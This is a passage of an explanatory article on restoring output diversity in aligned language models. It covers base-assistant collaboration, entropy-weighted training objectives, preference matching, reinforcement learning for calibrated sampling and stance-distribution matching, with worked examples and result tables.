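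Asking for several pieces of writing at once can lower their quality, especially with smaller models. The larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost less quality than the smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Very long lists also made the answers worse, so for creative writing the researchers asked for five at a time.

The probabilities a model writes down aren't necessarily right in any useful sense. When asked for US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave each one a probability. Averaged over ten lists, these probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. This suggests the assistant still has information about the base model's spread. But those frequencies don't measure how likely an answer is to be right or how many people hold an opinion.

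### Letting the base model write some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a base model and its assistant version write each reply together, to combine the variety of the first with the quality of the second. Ten replies from the Llama 3 base model contained about eight distinct answers on average, compared with 2.6 for the assistant, but a reward model scored the assistant's replies at 7.6 and the base model's at 1.3.

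A rule determines which model writes next. In the most successful version, the assistant handles punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes if its most likely next token has a probability below some threshold, which suggests that several continuations would work. Otherwise, the assistant writes. Raising the threshold means the base model writes more of the text. The base model contributes most near the start of a reply, where choices such as a story's characters are still open.

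On a combined measure of diversity and quality, the method did 21 percent better than the best alternative that needed no training. Human raters judged its replies more varied than the assistant's in 79 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64 percent on another. They also rated the method's replies higher for quality, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 on the first set. However, the researchers compared replies with similar scores from the reward model, about 5.9. The assistant scored 7.6 at its default settings in a separate test, so the comparison may not have shown the assistant at its best.

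The replies were still far from independent. On the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, 15 percent of results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 percent for a sampling method of equal quality that used only the assistant.

This approach requires access to both models, and many companies don't release their base models. When the threshold is high, replies sometimes end too early. Wang and colleagues also warn that more varied output could include more harmful output, and recommend filtering it.

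### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also change the training objective so that the model narrows less in the first place. The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, has two parts:

Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)] = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*₀(*x*)

The first sum on the right is the negative of the entropy, so penalizing it encourages a spread of answers. The other part encourages answers that the starting model considers likely. Standard training gives both parts the same weight, *b*. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, *a*, and the ideal model then becomes

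*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*)^(*b*/*a*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*a*)

Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, so that the difference in reward is log 1.5, and the starting model chooses each equally often. After training, the model's odds of choosing A are 1.5^(1/*a*). If *a* is 0.1, as in standard training with a *b* of 0.1, the model chooses A 98 percent of the time. If *a* is 0.2, it chooses A 88 percent of the time, and if *a* is 1, 60 percent.

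Xiao and colleagues give the entropy a weight of 1 and drop the starting model's part altogether, which they call preference matching. If *p* is now the probability of A, the objective, apart from a constant, is

*p* log 1.5 − *p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Its slope, log 1.5 − log *p* + log(1 − *p*), is zero when *p*/(1 − *p*) = 1.5, so *p* is 0.6. The model ends up with the raters' 60/40 split even if it started by giving A 99 percent. When raters' preferences match the 60/30/10 split in the running example, the model also ends up at 60/30/10, whereas standard training with a *b* of 0.1 gives A 99.95 percent.

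But the starting model's part also helps keep the text readable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, nearly all nonsense, and the new objective gives each of them some probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, it wrote unnatural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training.

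They therefore apply preference matching only to texts to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and use the ordinary penalty for the rest. On a Llama 2 model, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent, while perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The average reply also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the reported entropy, which seems to be per token, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. A long text can vary in more ways than a short one, so a model can increase its entropy reward by writing longer replies. The better match may therefore not mean the model expressed more opinions.

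Slocum and colleagues' method keeps some of the starting model's influence. It gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. Quality still fell as *a* grew, and the best results came from values of *a* between standard training and full matching. On the hardest grade-school math problems, with 128 attempts at each, the method did 10 percent better than standard training. Standard training did best on the easy and medium problems, where extra variety mostly adds mistakes.

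Matching the raters' split exactly would be a mistake on questions with a right answer. If 40 percent of raters choose a wrong sum, the model should not give that sum 40 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste, so someone has to separate those prompts from the rest.

### Teaching a model to sample what it can state

An assistant may not follow a distribution even when the prompt states it. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time.

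*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's failure to choose at random can cause harm. Gu and colleagues told Google's Gemini models to act as a guard that inspects one of four servers, choosing each equally often. An attacker who has watched the guard will attack the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds 75 percent of the time against a truly random guard, but would succeed 97 to 99.9 percent of the time against three Gemini models. The paper also found that strong models can turn a random number from outside into a correct draw from simple distributions, so the easiest fix is to have a program supply the number.

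Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, train a Qwen assistant with 1.5 billion parameters to do the sampling itself. Before training, when the prompt described a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. After training, it gave 0.041, which is still about eight times too high.

The training uses a common form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to the same prompt, here 64, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers with above-average rewards then become more likely. Whether the answers appear in the right shares depends on the whole group, but the model would learn nothing if every answer received the group's score, because each reward would equal the average and the difference would always be zero.

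Comparing the scores of several groups does produce a signal, but that signal can favor the worse model. A model that never outputs heads always misses the coin's target frequency of heads by 0.005. A perfect sampler will sometimes get one or two heads in 64 tosses, so its groups miss by about 0.007 on average and it scores worse.

Arabi and colleagues instead reward each answer according to how rare it is in the group compared with its target:

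reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other samples)

Suppose the target is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and ten samples contain eight A's and two B's. For each A, seven of the other nine samples are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.60 − 0.78), or −0.36. For each B, one of the other nine is B, so its reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.11), or 0.38. Training therefore makes B more likely and A less likely. C can't earn a reward until it appears in a sample. If all the samples are A, their rewards are again identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs some spread to start with.

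The researchers trained the model on 80 distributions and tested it on 100 from families that weren't in the training set. The table gives the median distance from the target distribution beyond what chance would produce, so a perfect sampler would score 0. It also gives scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

| Method | Distance | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
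| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Training directly on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Rewarding under-produced answers | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

The new reward did best without harming the model's other abilities, though most of the error remained. Verbalized sampling helped little because the probabilities this small model wrote down were about as wrong as its samples. This fits the finding that the method works better on larger models.

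Training on opinion surveys and draws from an urn worked better, removing 80 to 92 percent of the error on new prompts of the same kinds. When the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from a respondent's country, the training removed 56 to 69 percent. It also lowered the knowledge score by 2 points.

### Fixing the share of each perspective

Essays and advice have too many possible wordings for anyone to list a target probability for each, so Dierking and colleagues set targets for how often each perspective should appear. The developer chooses these targets, and training maximizes the usual reward while keeping each perspective's share close to its target.

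They prove that the ideal result changes only each view's share. Suppose standard training would give view A 98 percent and view B 2 percent, and the developer wants exactly 60/40. The ideal result multiplies the probability of every text that expresses A by 60/98, and of every text that expresses B by 40/2. B appears 20 times as often, and its best-written arguments are still the most likely among texts that express B. Preference matching applies to individual texts, so a view can gain share just because it has more acceptable wordings. Setting the shares by perspective avoids this.

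If the developer allows the shares to differ somewhat from the target, the ideal shares are a logarithmic pool of the target shares and those from standard training. With equal weights, A gets 90 percent in the example, so a loose constraint leaves most of the majority's advantage in place.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one model to find the prompts that involve a given value and another to rate which side each reply takes. It compares the target with the ratings pooled across those prompts, because measuring the shares for each prompt would require many samples. An assistant could therefore reach 60/40 by always taking one side on 60 percent of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider a target across prompts more natural for deployed assistants, but the assistant in the running example could still meet such a target while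 answering A all 100 times.

So far they have tested it only in two small experiments with a Llama model. In both, the model came to favor the rewarded side of one value while its answers on another value moved closer to the target. They have not yet tested whether the method keeps a model steerable.

### Who sets the target, and who needs a varied sampler?

In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses the share each answer gets. In preference matching, the shares depend on whoever compares the replies, and in collaboration with a base model, they depend largely on whoever wrote the training text. In the experiments by Arabi and colleagues, the shares usually came from the prompt. Dierking and colleagues treat choosing values as a normative problem, separate from the technical one of making a model follow them. None of these methods ensures that an answer with a 60 percent share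 is right 60 percent of the time.

A model's answers can be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs varied more than the data they were meant to match, and that further training could correct both too much and too little spread. A higher diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without a target level of spread to compare it with.

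Even an assistant that samples perfectly from the full spread of answers can serve a reader poorly if they ask only once. On a contested question, that reader sees one side, chosen by chance. A single reply that gives both sides' arguments and says roughly how opinion divides would be more useful. On a factual question, the most likely answer, given with its chance of being wrong, is more useful than an answer drawn at random.

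Real variation matters when people use many outputs together, as in a simulated survey or a search for story ideas. It also matters when an agent has to be unpredictable, as the guard does. Describing the range isn't enough in that case, because the guard still has to pick a server.

Restoring the spread can also improve a single reply, because sample-and-summarize can report only the alternatives that appear in the samples.
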